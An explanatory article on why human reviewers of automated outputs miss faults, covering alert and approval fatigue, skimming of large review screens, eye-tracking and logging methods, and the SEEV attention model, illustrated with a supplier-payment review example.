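# Human review of automated systems: alert fatigue, skimming and the size of the review screen

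## What a review step is for and the two ways it is overloaded

A review step is a point in an automated workflow where a person must approve, reject or correct an output before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist signs a report that software has drafted, or a programmer reads a proposed change before it enters the shared code. A user might also click to allow the next step of an AI agent, a program that carries out a task in many steps and can edit files or run commands. People often call this a "human in the loop". Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, and a review step is one common form of it.

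The purpose of a review step is to reduce harm. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that mitigates the risks of using an AI system, and they judge its effectiveness by how far it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. By that standard, pressing "approve" has no value in itself, since a reviewer can do it all day, on time and with every entry logged, without preventing any harm. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, because it gives people responsibility without the means to stop anything.

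### The parts of a review step

A system proposes something, such as a payment, a diagnosis or a change to a program, and sends it to a person as a request. Each request is one case that needs one decision. It contains fields, which are separately readable pieces of information such as an amount, a lab value or a changed file. The reviewer reads some or all of the fields and decides. In software development, the request is usually a pull request, a set of code changes that a colleague examines before anyone merges it.

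Gaube and colleagues describe the overseer's work as a loop of monitoring, assessing risk, deciding and intervening. They treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong until the evidence warrants stepping in. This requires that the relevant information is available and that the person notices it and understands what it means. To intervene, the reviewer needs the authority and skill to reject, and rejecting must be feasible within the time and cost the work allows.

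The aims in the same framework also differ in how much they require of the reviewer. The least demanding is handover, where a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. Error detection is harder, since the person must spot bad outputs while the system appears to be working normally. Synergy, where person and system together do better than either alone, is the hardest, because the person must stop the bad outputs and also let the good ones through. A review step exists for error detection, but whoever pays for one wants something close to synergy, since a reviewer who rejects every payment stops all fraud but also blocks every legitimate payment.

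### An example: supplier payments

A company's accounting system might propose payments to suppliers and show each proposal to a reviewer on one screen. The screen has 40 fields, including the supplier's name and address, invoice number, purchase order, amount, currency, tax code, due date and bank account. The reviewer sees 120 proposals a day.

In a few of them, somebody or something has changed the bank account number, so the payment would go to the wrong account. The supplier and the invoice are real, and the other 39 fields, including the amount, are correct. The reviewer can catch the error only by looking at the account number and having some way to know that it is not the supplier's.

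### Too many requests, or too much in each

In the example, the number of requests is 120 a day and the size of each is 40 fields, which makes 4,800 fields a day. A workload of 480 requests with 10 fields each has the same total but is likely to go wrong in a different way. When the reviewer answers the same question 480 times a day, and the answer is nearly always yes, the reviewer is likely to take each request less seriously. With 40 fields on the screen, the reviewer may take every request seriously and still never look at the bank account.

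The two loads interact, since reviewers have more time for each request when there are fewer of them, but they need different fixes. Cutting the number of requests still leaves the bank account as one of 40 fields on the screen, and shortening the screen does not make the hundredth prompt of the morning less routine.

Writers on AI agents often describe both problems under one name, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) treats them separately. The first is that users approve prompt after prompt until they stop paying close attention. The second is the amount of material behind each decision: the agent's reasoning, its plans, the tools it picked and the content it produced. The term "oversight saturation", from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), refers mainly to the first problem. It covers agents producing more than people can review,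 and repeated approval requests wearing down scrutiny until review becomes a reflex.

A short request can still be hard to review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 290 reports about AI agents and users' files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on a mode that allows every action without asking, because otherwise they would have had to answer hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, some of which are also among the 80, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. A one-line command that runs a script takes little reading, yet approving it authorises whatever the script contains. Such prompts fail because they leave out information the user needs, regardless of how much there is to read.

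Ignored alerts in medicine are a partial parallel. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, compared two explanations for why clinicians ignore them. One was cognitive overload, in which clinicians have too much information and too little time to pick out what is relevant. The other was desensitization, in which they respond less as the same alert repeats. The study used three and a half years of records from 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City, including more than 1.2 million reminders about recommended care such as vaccinations.

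Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder they received per patient visit, and 10% less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats for the same patient. The number of patients or visits in a year made no measurable difference. Acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time, although desensitization would predict a decline. Ancker and colleagues do cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

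So the load within one visit mattered more than the year's total. That is consistent with treating size as a separate concern, but it is far from showing that 40 fields are worse than 10. The study measured responses to reminders, which clinicians are meant to act on, while a field only has to be read. It also compared clinicians with one another without changing their work, and counted acceptances without checking which ones were right. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more of the care reminders, which a simple overload account doesn't easily explain.

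### Fatigue, habituation, skimming and their neighbours

An alert interrupts someone to warn of a possible problem, such as an interaction between two prescribed drugs. Overriding an alert means dismissing it and carrying on with the original action. An alert warns a person about their own action, whereas at a review step a person can object to the system's action. Evidence about alerts is relevant to approvals because in both cases the easy click lets the action go ahead. The comparison is limited, though, because a doctor who overrides an alert is relying on her own judgement, while a reviewer who approves a request is accepting the system's.

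Alert fatigue is a decline in appropriate responses to alerts after exposure to many of them, especially unimportant ones. The word "appropriate" is needed because many overrides are correct. *Understanding “Alert Fatigue” in Primary Care* (Litchfield, 2025) points out that general practitioners may justifiably regard some reminders as irrelevant, and that the problem begins when they also disregard relevant ones. A high override rate therefore does not prove fatigue, even one as high as the 79.8% that *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025), an unreviewed preprint, calculates across studies of drug interaction alerts.

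Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found an operational definition of alert fatigue in only one, which used the number of alerts as a stand-in for fatigue. They recommend measuring a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. This is demanding, because someone must establish the baseline and judge which responses were appropriate, but it distinguishes tired clinicians from bad alerts. Clinicians interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* blamed poor timing and irrelevance as well as the number of alerts.

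Approval fatigue is the same decline when the response is permission for an automated system to act. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) reports that people who review agent-written code approve more of it over time with less scrutiny, and approval fatigue is an obvious possible cause.

Habituation is one mechanism that could produce either kind of fatigue. It is the weakening of a response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. Dissegna, Turatto and Chiandetti (2021), in *Context-Specific Habituation*, describe it as the ability to learn to ignore irrelevant stimuli. The standard definition, which *Habituation to pain* quotes from Rankin and colleagues (2009), excludes sensory and motor fatigue, so a reviewer can be habituated without being tired.

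Skimming means deciding on a request after reading only some of its fields. Its main cause is the size of the request. For example, a payments reviewer who checks only the supplier's name and the amount before approving will miss any wrong bank account. A flood of requests can also cause skimming by leaving less time for each, but a large review screen can cause it on the first request of the day, before fatigue and habituation build up.

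Research on automation describes two other problems that can occur without either kind of overload. Automation complacency means checking a system less because it is trusted. A reviewer with five short requests a day can become complacent if the system has been right for a year. Vigilance decrement means detecting less the longer one keeps watch. It can affect someone who watches a quiet display and receives no requests. Gaube and colleagues note that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring.

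The pattern of misses over many payments might reveal which of these was at work, though a single approved payment to a wrong account will not. If reviewers miss errors as often at nine in the morning as at four in the afternoon, that suggests skimming. If misses climb through a shift and drop after a break, time on watch is the more likely cause. A slow climb over months points to habituation or growing trust. These are only clues, since several causes can be present at once.

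### Four outcomes, and why the approval rate hides them

A request is either sound or faulty, and the reviewer either approves or rejects it, so there are four possible outcomes. (A correction counts here as a rejection of the original.) The table shows these outcomes for two imaginary reviewers who each handle 1,000 requests, 20 of them faulty.

| Outcome | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
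| Fault caught (faulty request rejected) | 18 | 2 |
| Fault approved (faulty request approved) | 2 | 18 |
| Sound request approved | 978 | 962 |
| Sound request rejected | 2 | 18 |
| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Unsafe approval rate | 10% | 90% |

Reviewers A and B both approve 980 requests, but A catches nine in ten faults and B catches one in ten. The approval rate doesn't reveal this difference. Accuracy is not much better as a measure, because a third reviewer who approved everything unread would make the right decision 98% of the time.

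The arithmetic behind this is short. The base rate is the share of all requests that contain a real fault, here 2%. The unsafe approval rate is the share of faulty requests that the reviewer approves, and the legitimate approval rate is the share of sound requests that the reviewer approves. Then:

approval rate = base rate × unsafe approval rate + (1 − base rate) × legitimate approval rate

At a base rate of 2%, the first product is at most two percentage points. If a reviewer went from catching every fault to catching none, and treated sound requests as before, the approval rate would rise by two points, or two or three extra approvals in 120 requests.

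A high catch rate can mislead just as badly when reported alone. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), the overseers, which were language models and not people, rejected 99% of errors but also 58% of correct recommendations. Signal detection theory separates sensitivity, how well a reviewer tells faulty from sound, from the criterion, how readily the reviewer rejects. The difference matters for large screens because a reviewer who never looks at the bank account has no sensitivity to a wrong one, and telling that reviewer to be more suspicious will mostly lead them to reject more sound payments.

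The word "hit" means different things in different papers. *Beyond Accuracy* counts a rejected error as a hit, while *Beyond AI advice* (2026) counts accepted correct advice as a hit. *Beyond AI advice* also calls accepted incorrect advice a "false alarm", which would be a miss in *Beyond Accuracy*. The terms "unsafe approval rate" and "legitimate approval rate" avoid the confusion. Under either definition, somebody has to know which requests were faulty to fill in the table, and in ordinary work the faults that a reviewer approved often haven't been found yet.

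## Finding out which fields reviewers read

The company in the payments example may not learn for months which wrong payments its reviewers approved, but it can find out much sooner whether they look at the bank account number.

Experts can misjudge where people look. In *Eye-Tracking Analysis from a Flight-Director-Use and Pilot-Monitoring Study*, Zaal, Lombaerts and colleagues tested a prediction by instructor pilots at a US airline. The instructors thought that pilots would look at the main flight display more when the flight director, a steering guide on that display, was switched on. In a simulator, 17 pilots spent 41% of the final approach looking at the display with the guide on and 49% with it off. This was the opposite of what the instructors predicted, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.056).

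### How an eye tracker records reading

An eye tracker uses cameras to estimate where a person's eyes are pointing many times a second. At 60 readings a second, it records 1,800 gaze points from a reviewer who spends 30 seconds on a payment. The eyes hold nearly still on one spot (a fixation), then jump to another (a saccade). People take in detail during fixations. Software distinguishes fixations from saccades by speed, and Zaal and colleagues set the boundary at 100 degrees per second.

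To connect gaze to content, researchers divide the screen into areas of interest. An area might be a section of a doctor's note, a cockpit display or a box drawn around the account number. Dwell time is the total time that a person's gaze rests in one area, and it is often given as a proportion:

proportion dwell time = time with the gaze in the area ÷ total time on the task

If the reviewer's gaze rests on the account number for 0.6 seconds of those 30, the proportion is 2%. Long sections take longer to read, so researchers also calculate a reading rate, which is the amount of text in an area divided by the dwell time. Zaal and colleagues add neglect latency, the time between looking away from an area and looking back, which matters for displays that change while someone is watching them.

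An eye tracker needs careful calibration to tell small areas of a screen apart. Zaal and colleagues could tell which of eight large areas a pilot was looking at but not which part of a display, because they had not calibrated the equipment to each pilot's eyes. On a payment screen with 40 small fields side by side, a poorly calibrated tracker could record a look at the due date as a look at the account number. Zaal and colleagues also discarded the data from two of their 19 pilots, one of whom wore glasses, because the tracker often lost their gaze.

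### Doctors reading progress notes

A progress note is a hospital doctor's regular record of a patient's condition and treatment. Brown, Marquard and colleagues (2014), in *What Do Physicians Read (and Ignore) in Electronic Progress Notes?*, tracked the eyes of ten hospitalists, doctors who specialise in treating inpatients, while each read three electronic notes. The researchers measured how long each doctor spent on each section and how fast they read it. They also asked the doctors to simulate a spoken handover of each patient to a colleague, and interviewed them afterwards.

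The doctors spent the most time on "Impression and Plan", where the note's author says what is wrong with the patient and what to do about it, and they read it very slowly. They spent less time on the medication list, vital signs and laboratory results, and read them very fast, even where these sections held more content than "Impression and Plan". Only 9% of what the doctors said in their handovers came from outside "Impression and Plan".

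The doctors that Brown and colleagues observed slowed down for the plan section and sped through the data, so length alone does not explain why they spent most of their time on the plan. In a separate sample of 4,938 hospital progress notes, which averaged 886 words, the plan contained most of the text, so a doctor who read every word at the same speed would also spend most time there. *A comparative observational study of inpatient clinical note-entry and reading/retrieval styles* also found that physicians turned to the plan first in progress notes, though the order of sections is a separate design question.

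*Electronic health record note review in an outpatient specialty clinic* concludes that ophthalmologists and their staff do little manual review of notes, and suggests that time pressure and inefficient record systems may contribute.

Brown and colleagues measured reading and handovers, but neither shows whether a doctor missed something in the neglected sections that should have changed the patient's care. There is a reasonable case that little was lost. A good plan section already mentions the abnormal potassium result and what to do about it, so reading the plan slowly and glancing at the numbers may be an efficient way to prepare a handover. The 9% figure is consistent with this, since a doctor could have read a result in the laboratory section and then repeated it in words that also appear in the plan.

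That defence is much weaker for a review step. The doctors relied on whoever wrote the plan to notice what mattered in the data. When a person reviews an automated proposal, the system has usually written the summary, and the reviewer is there to catch the system's mistakes. A reviewer who reads "invoice matches purchase order, payment due Friday" and skips the bank details is relying on the system's own summary of the work they are supposed to check.

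*Sex Differences in Electronic Health Record Navigation Strategies* addresses more directly what readers miss. In the study, 93 physicians reviewed a simulated patient record containing 14 patient safety items while an eye tracker followed their gaze, and the researchers counted how many items each physician recognised. Some physicians moved their eyes around the record a good deal, while others looked longer at fewer points. No gaze measure predicted how many items they recognised. Measures such as average fixation length describe a person's general way of looking, so the result does not show that physicians could recognise a safety item without looking at it.

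A designer has to know what a decision requires to judge whether a skipped field matters. To study this, Koopman, Steege and colleagues, in *Physician Information Needs and Electronic Health Records (EHRs)*, gave 16 primary care physicians simulated visit notes and collected what they highlighted. The same exercise would work for payments, but it shows only what reviewers believe they need. For example, a reviewer who has never seen a payment fraud may not highlight the bank account.

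### Pilots and the displays that show what the automation is doing

An airliner's automation works in modes. In one mode the aircraft begins its descent automatically at the planned point, and in another it holds its altitude. A small strip on the main flight display, the flight mode annunciator, shows which modes are active. Watching it is like reviewing in that a person has to notice when the automation is about to do the wrong thing. But a pilot watches continuously, while a reviewer receives separate requests.

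Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published the best-known study of this in 2007. Twenty experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. According to *What's it doing now?* (Mumaw, 2000), the ten captains and ten first officers came from two US airlines. They flew from San Francisco to Los Angeles and handled planned events, including a late runway change and new altitude instructions. Three times, the experimenters made the annunciator show a false mode to see whether the pilot would notice.

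The pilots watched basic flight parameters, such as speed and altitude, far more than the displays that showed what the automation was doing. They often failed to verify modes they had selected and often missed automatic mode changes. Sometimes they looked at the mode annunciator but did not work out what the mode meant for the aircraft.

Mumaw and Billman give figures for one of these events in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*. During the cruise, the experimenters put the aircraft into a mode in which it would not descend at the planned point. Only four of the 20 pilots made sure the correct mode was active before then. Nine of the other 16 looked at the wrong mode on the display and did nothing about it. Many of the pilots whose aircraft failed to descend said they were surprised.

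80% of the pilots did not catch the fault, and nine of them, more than half, had looked at the field that showed it. With eye tracking alone, researchers would have counted those nine as attentive. The pilots may not have registered which mode it was, or they may not have known what that mode would do. A clearer display might help with the first problem, and training with the second.

Pilots in a later NASA simulator study checked the annunciator often, which qualifies the idea that pilots neglect it. In Dill and Young's *Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data with Regards to the Complexity of Flight Deck*, ten airline crews made more than 230 simulated approaches. At least one of the two pilots was looking at the annunciator for about 12% of the flight. The pilot flying looked at it every 9.5 seconds on average and the pilot monitoring every 4.1 seconds, and the average look lasted less than two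 seconds.

Yet they looked at it slightly less than usual in the ten seconds around a mode change, so they probably did not see many of the changes happen. Dill and Young point out that even a pilot who scans diligently must remember the previous mode to know that it has changed, though they saw no significant effect on safety in these flights. The supplier payment has the same problem, because a wrong account number looks like any other. A reviewer can look at it every time and still miss the change unless the screen shows the old number or the reviewer remembers it.

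The experiment also included 27 flights in which another aircraft converged on the crew's path. In 13, the crew had correct traffic information in front of them but did not act on it or discuss it. Dill and Young suspected inattentional blindness, a failure to notice something unexpected in plain view while attending to another task.

*Analysis of Eye-Tracking Data During Conditions Conducive to Loss of Airplane State* (Dill, Young and colleagues) describes a second NASA experiment, with 11 crews. In one scenario, modelled on a fatal accident in 2009, the instrument measuring height above the ground failed late in the approach, and the automation reduced the engines to idle. Only a small number on the main flight display and a change on the annunciator revealed the problem. Eight of the 11 pilots flying looked at the annunciator within five seconds, but in five flights the pilot monitoring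 took more than 18 seconds to look at it.

Looking at the annunciator early did not always help. Several crews waited 30 to 60 seconds before disconnecting the automation. Some never mentioned the mode change or the failed instrument, although the eye-tracking data suggest that they looked at or near both. In one of the better-controlled flights, the pilot monitoring looked at the annunciator after two seconds and kept looking for 11. In a flight with much less stable control, the pilot monitoring took 35 seconds to look at it. The pilot flying had glanced at it, but neither pilot remarked on the change. These two flights suggest, though only weakly, that how long a pilot looks can matter as well as how soon.

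Zaal and colleagues compared pilots who caught planned problems with pilots who missed them. In one problem, a captain who was secretly working with the researchers asked for a flap setting while the aircraft was still flying about 20 knots too fast for it. The participant needed to check the airspeed and delay setting the flaps. Successful pilots seemed to look more at whichever display mattered for the problem, while unsuccessful pilots divided their attention in much the same way each time. The researchers ran no statistical tests on this comparison, and in some scenarios very few pilots failed. If the pattern is real, no fixed proportion of time per field would suit every payment, because a new supplier and a repeat invoice need different checks.

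### What gaze data leave out

Mumaw and Billman explain several ways in which pilots can look at something without noticing it, or notice it without looking directly at it. A pilot's eyes may rest on an instrument while they think about a holiday or listen to a radio message. Expectations can also make a pilot miss a value that is in plain view. In a well-known experiment that they cite, almost half of the viewers who were following one element of a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through it. Pilots can also notice a moving indicator from the corner of their eye.

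Gaze data are better at showing that someone did not read a field than that they did. Peripheral vision is unlikely to help much with reading an account number, so a reviewer who never looked directly at the number almost certainly did not check it on that screen. A reviewer who did look at it may still not have read it, or may have read it without comparing it with anything.

Long dwell times are also ambiguous. In another eye-tracking study of progress notes, seven participants read notes for four patient cases and then summarised them aloud. The researchers found no relationship between the time a participant spent on a section and how much of the summary came from it. Seven people are too few to rule out a relationship, and Brown and colleagues found that reading time and handover content were both concentrated in the plan. Still, the result is plausible, because a reader can take in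 a critical blood result in one second and spend a minute on a badly written paragraph. *Clinicians’ Visual Attention During Suicide Screening Encounters* notes that longer or more frequent fixations on a record screen can reflect high mental demand. A payments team that sees reviewers lingering on the tax code should ask whether they find it useful or confusing.

Some evidence supports using gaze data. *Leveraging Eye Tracking to Prioritize Relevant Medical Record Data* describes software that learns which patient data to bring to a doctor's attention. Models trained on where doctors looked performed about as well as models trained on the items doctors selected by hand, which suggests that gaze contains much of the same information about what doctors find relevant. This result does not show whether the doctors overlooked something they should have found relevant.

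Most of these studies have small samples. Four successes among 20 pilots, for example, give a 95% confidence interval of about 6% to 44% for the true success rate. The participants were doctors and pilots in simulations, and people who know a camera is recording their eyes may read more carefully than usual. None of the studies tracked someone approving payments or the actions of an AI agent.

Even good recordings need a standard to compare them with, and aviation does not have a complete one. In *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, Sarter (2024) reviewed the research and held focus groups with aviation professionals for the US Federal Aviation Administration. She concluded that significant gaps remain in what is known about effective scanning. A payments team has a somewhat easier task because it can state in advance which fields would reveal which errors.

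### Phone users and app permissions

In 2012, Adrienne Porter Felt and colleagues studied Android's permission screen, which was much closer to an approval prompt. Before a user installed an app, the screen listed the permissions it requested, such as access to contacts or location. The user could read the list and cancel, or simply continue. They surveyed 308 Android users online and observed and interviewed another 25 in a laboratory.

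In both groups, 17% of people paid attention during installation to the permissions that were supposed to inform their consent. Only 3% of the online respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions mean, so many of those who read the permissions would not have understood them well.

The two methods agree, which makes the finding more credible, since the survey relied on self-reports. The comparison with workplace review is limited because nobody paid these users to check permissions, and someone who has already chosen an app has a reason to hurry past the list. Android has since moved many permission requests to the moment when an app needs them. Still, the study shows that a researcher can measure attention and understanding separately, without an eye tracker.

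### A procedure for an ordinary approval screen

Most teams that run a review step have no eye tracker, but their software can log what reviewers do, and asking reviewers a few questions can fill in some of what the logs miss. A team that reviews supplier payments could take the following steps.

1. **List what each field is for.** For each of the 40 fields, write down which error it would reveal and what the reviewer should compare it with. For the account number, the error is a diverted payment and the comparison is with an earlier or independently confirmed number. Some fields will turn out to reveal nothing.

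2. **Log the time.** Record when each request appears and when the reviewer decides, and separate out any time when another window was in front. Look at the whole spread as well as the average. In *Physicians’ use of a digital tool with information views*, 29 physicians took an average of 24 minutes and 20 seconds over a chart review, but times ranged from under 10 minutes to almost 57. An average would hide a reviewer who approves most payments in two seconds and spends ten minutes on a few.

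3. **Log scrolling.** For each field, record how long it was in the visible part of the screen. If the account number is below the bottom edge and the reviewer approves without scrolling, they did not read it there. They may have seen it elsewhere, such as on the attached invoice, so the team should also log whether they opened attachments. On a screen that fits all 40 fields at once, this step reveals nothing about which ones the reviewer read.

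4. **Log opened panels.** If the bank details are in a panel that the reviewer has to open, record when it opens and closes. The physicians in the chart-review study had separate views of the record, which made a breakdown possible. They spent 24% of their time on the view about the patient, 20% on the list of clinical notes and 18% on summaries of health problems. Teams should be wary of hiding fields just to measure them, because an extra click may discourage people from looking.

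5. **Ask recall questions on a sample.** After about one decision in 20, hide the request and ask about one field. With 120 payments a day, that is six questions per reviewer. The reviewer has already decided, so the question cannot change that decision. Mumaw and Billman describe a similar technique for pilots, in which an evaluator briefly covers the display and asks for a current value. They warn that questions asked later also test memory, so the question should come immediately.

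6. **Check what reviewers understand.** In a separate session, ask what a field means and what they would do if it were wrong. The experimenters in the 747-400 study tested the pilots' knowledge of the automation after the flight for the same reason. A reviewer may see that a payment is going to a different country from the supplier's address and not know that this calls for a phone call.

The recall questions need some care. If nearly every payment is in euros, a reviewer can name the currency without having looked. It is better to ask about a value that varies, such as the last four digits of the account number, and to offer four plausible answers. Some people will still guess correctly. If *c* is the share of correct answers and *m* is the number of options, then the estimated share of reviewers who knew the answer is:

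known = (c − 1/m) ÷ (1 − 1/m)

If reviewers answer 40% of four-option questions correctly, the estimated share of answers they knew is (0.40 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or 20%, assuming they guessed at random when they did not know. With 100 answers, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points, so the true figure could be roughly 7% to 33%. One reviewer who answers six questions a day, all about the same field, would need about 17 working days to produce 100 answers.

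A reviewer can read a field and still answer a question about it wrongly. Someone who compared two account numbers and saw that they matched has no reason to remember the digits. The team should therefore ask the same kind of question about a field that reviewers almost certainly read, such as the amount. If reviewers usually remember the amount but do no better than chance on the account number, they are probably skimming. If they remember neither, the questions may be too hard, or the reviewers may not be reading anything.

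If the questions always concern the account number, reviewers will start reading it to pass the test, and the results will no longer show what they ordinarily read. Rotating the fields and keeping the sample small reduce this effect. If managers use the logs to rank staff, reviewers have a reason to scroll to the bottom and open every panel without reading, which would make the logs useless for improving the screen.

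| Measure | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Time to decision | Decisions too fast for anyone to have read the request | Which fields the reviewer read, or whether a slow decision was careful |
| Scrolling | Fields that never appeared on the screen | Whether the reviewer read a field that did appear |
| Opened panels | Whether the reviewer chose to open a group of fields | Which field in the group they read |
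| Recall questions | Whether reviewers took in some fields more than others | Whether someone who forgot a value had checked it |
| Eye tracking | Fields the reviewer never looked at | Whether the reviewer understood what they looked at |

These measures are most useful together. If the bank details panel stays closed in 85% of approved payments, the team knows without recall questions that reviewers did not check the account number there for those payments. If reviewers open the panel almost every time but their answers about the account number are no better than chance, they probably open it out of habit. If they open it and remember the number, they have read it, but only seeded faults can test whether they would reject a wrong one.

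## Estimating how much a reviewer can read, and why the rest is skipped

A payments reviewer who reads six of 40 fields has chosen those six, perhaps without thinking about it. Psychologists who study pilots have a model that predicts this kind of choice. Combined with a calculation of reading time, the model helps estimate how many faults a reviewer could catch and which ones they are likely to miss.

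### The SEEV model of attention

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and his colleagues developed the SEEV model to predict where people look when they have several things to watch. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built the model into NASA software that simulates pilots. They give this formula:

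P(AOI) = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

P(AOI) is the probability that a person attends to an area of interest. The capital letters describe properties of the display and its surroundings, and the lower-case letters are the weights of those properties. The sum can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so it is easiest to treat it as a score, where a higher value means the person is more likely to look there.

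Gore and colleagues measure the four terms as follows:

- **Salience (S)** is how strongly an event catches the eye. It ranges from 1 for a change with no increase in brightness to 4 for flashing. A display on which nothing is happening has none.
- **Effort (EF)** is the work of moving the eyes to the area. The software divides the angle from the current point of gaze by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1. Effort is the only term that lowers the score.
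- **Expectancy (EX)** is how often new information appears there, from 0 (none) to 1 (high). An altimeter that falls at a constant rate scores 0, because the pilot can predict it.
- **Value (V)** is the importance of each task multiplied by the area's relevance to that task, added up over all the tasks. If avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading 0.2, and the front window's relevance to them is 0.6 and 0.1, the window's value is (0.8 × 0.6) + (0.2 × 0.1) = 0.5.

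### The amount and the account number

The same formula can compare two fields on the payment screen. Suppose the reviewer thinks of the job mainly as checking that the company owes the money (importance 0.8) and only partly as checking that the money is going to the right place (0.2). The amount has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and none to the second. The bank account number has no relevance to the first task and 0.9 to the second. The amount is 10 degrees from where the reviewer is looking and the account number 30 degrees. With all the weights set to 1, the scores are:

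| Term | Amount | Bank account number |
|---|---|---|
| Salience | 0 | 0 |
| Effort | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Expectancy | 1 | 0 |
| Value | 0.48 | 0.18 |
| Score | 1.37 | −0.15 |

The amount scores far higher than the account number, mostly because of expectancy. The amount differs from one payment to the next, while the account number has been right every time the reviewer has checked it.

A manager might respond by telling reviewers that diverted payments are now their main concern. If the two tasks swap importance, the account number's score rises to 0.39 and the amount's falls to 1.01, so the amount still comes first. If the screen instead highlights an account number that has changed since the last payment, the account number gains a salience of 2 and its score becomes 1.85, even with the original priorities.

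These inputs are invented, and other weights would give other results. The model also needs some adapting, because it was designed for displays that change while someone watches them. The table sets expectancy for the account number to 0 because the reviewer has learned not to expect a wrong number. Taken literally, expectancy would be high, since the digits change with every new supplier. Measuring effort as an angle also leaves out most of the work of checking an account number, which is finding the supplier's real number and comparing the two.

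The model has predicted where pilots look well. Wickens, Goh and colleagues, in *Attentional models multitask pilot performance using advanced display technology*, tracked 12 pilots in a simulator, and an expected-value model of this kind accounted for 94% of the variance in their scanning. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, report that SEEV predicted more than 90% of the variance in how pilots of light aircraft divided their looking time. The figure was 75% for the Boeing 747 study in which most pilots failed to catch a false mode. Designers can use such models to narrow down layouts before testing them with people, as Steelman, McCarley and colleagues (2017) propose in *Theory-based Models of Attention in Visual Workspaces*. These results support the model for cockpits, where a trained pilot watches perhaps a dozen areas, but they may not apply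 to a form with 40 small fields.

It is also easier to predict what a reviewer will look at than what they will decide. *Attention Dynamics and Adaptive Decision Support in C5ISR* (2026) tested visual and auditory cues in a simulated military command task. Participants noticed more events when a sound accompanied the visual cue, but they were not significantly more likely to call up the decision support they needed to respond. Similarly, a reviewer might notice a highlighted account number but still not phone the supplier.

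### A reading budget

SEEV ranks the fields, and the time available determines how far down the ranking a reviewer gets. Suppose that each field takes 1.5 seconds to read. All 40 fields then take 60 seconds, and 120 requests take two hours. A reviewer who spends nine seconds on each request finishes the day's work in 18 minutes. The number of fields that this reviewer reads, and the largest share of faults they could catch, are:

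fields read = seconds per request ÷ seconds per field = 9 ÷ 1.5 = 6

largest share of faults caught = fields read ÷ fields on the screen = 6 ÷ 40 = 15%

So the unsafe approval rate would be at least 85%. If 2% of requests are faulty, the reviewer receives two or three faulty payments a day and catches about one every three days.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- Every field takes 1.5 seconds. This is a round number chosen for the example. Wickens and colleagues used a rate of two fixations a second in their model of pilots, which would allow three fixations per field. That may be enough for an amount or a date, but it is probably too few to compare a 22-character account number with another one.
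- The reviewer spends no time deciding, clicking or rereading.
- The reviewer recognises every fault in a field they read. Nine of the pilots in the 747 study looked at the wrong mode and did nothing, so this is generous.
- Each faulty request has one fault, which is equally likely to be in any of the 40 fields.

Changing the reading time per field changes the results in proportion. At three seconds a field, the reviewer reads three fields and can catch at most 7.5% of faults. Reading every field would take four hours a day.

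Changing the last assumption has a much larger effect. Suppose that half of all faults are in the account number and the rest are spread evenly over the other 39 fields. A reviewer who reads six fields but skips the account number can catch at most 6/39 of the second half, or about 8% of all faults. If the reviewer spends the same nine seconds but reads the account number instead of one of those six fields, the maximum rises to 50% plus 5/39 of the other half, or about 56%.

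A team therefore needs to know where its faults occur before it can say whether nine seconds is too short. Past errors are a partial guide.

The budget also shows that lack of time does not always explain skimming. Two hours of reading is feasible for someone whose whole job is approving payments, and 120 requests over an eight-hour day allow four minutes each. A reviewer in that position who still spends nine seconds on each has decided, in effect, that the other 34 fields are not worth reading. Wickens (2014), in *Effort in Human Factors Performance and Decision Making*, describes a similar trade-off. When people choose where to look, when to stop searching and how to decide, they weigh the effort against what they expect to gain, sometimes consciously and sometimes not.

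### What people do with more information

A reviewer who did read all 40 fields might not decide any better. The best-known evidence is an experiment that the psychologist Paul Slovic described to investment researchers in a 1973 talk, *Behavioral problems of adhering to a decision policy*. He chose horse racing as a convenient setting for studying the stresses of information overload.

*Do You Really Need More Information?* (1999), from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, describes an experiment with eight experienced handicappers, people who predict horse races from past performance. Each handicapper saw a list of 88 variables, such as the jockey's record and the weight the horse would carry, and chose the 5, 10, 20 and 40 he would most want. The handicappers then received disguised data for 40 real races. They ranked the top five horses in each race four times, using 5, 10,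 20 and 40 variables, and stated their confidence each time.

Average accuracy was the same at all four levels of information. With more information, three handicappers became less accurate, two more accurate and three stayed about the same. All eight became more confident. With five variables their confidence matched their accuracy, and with more they were overconfident. The handicappers also judged some races twice, and the extract in *Study of Horse Handicappers* (Big Al, 2020) reports that they contradicted themselves more often when they had more information.

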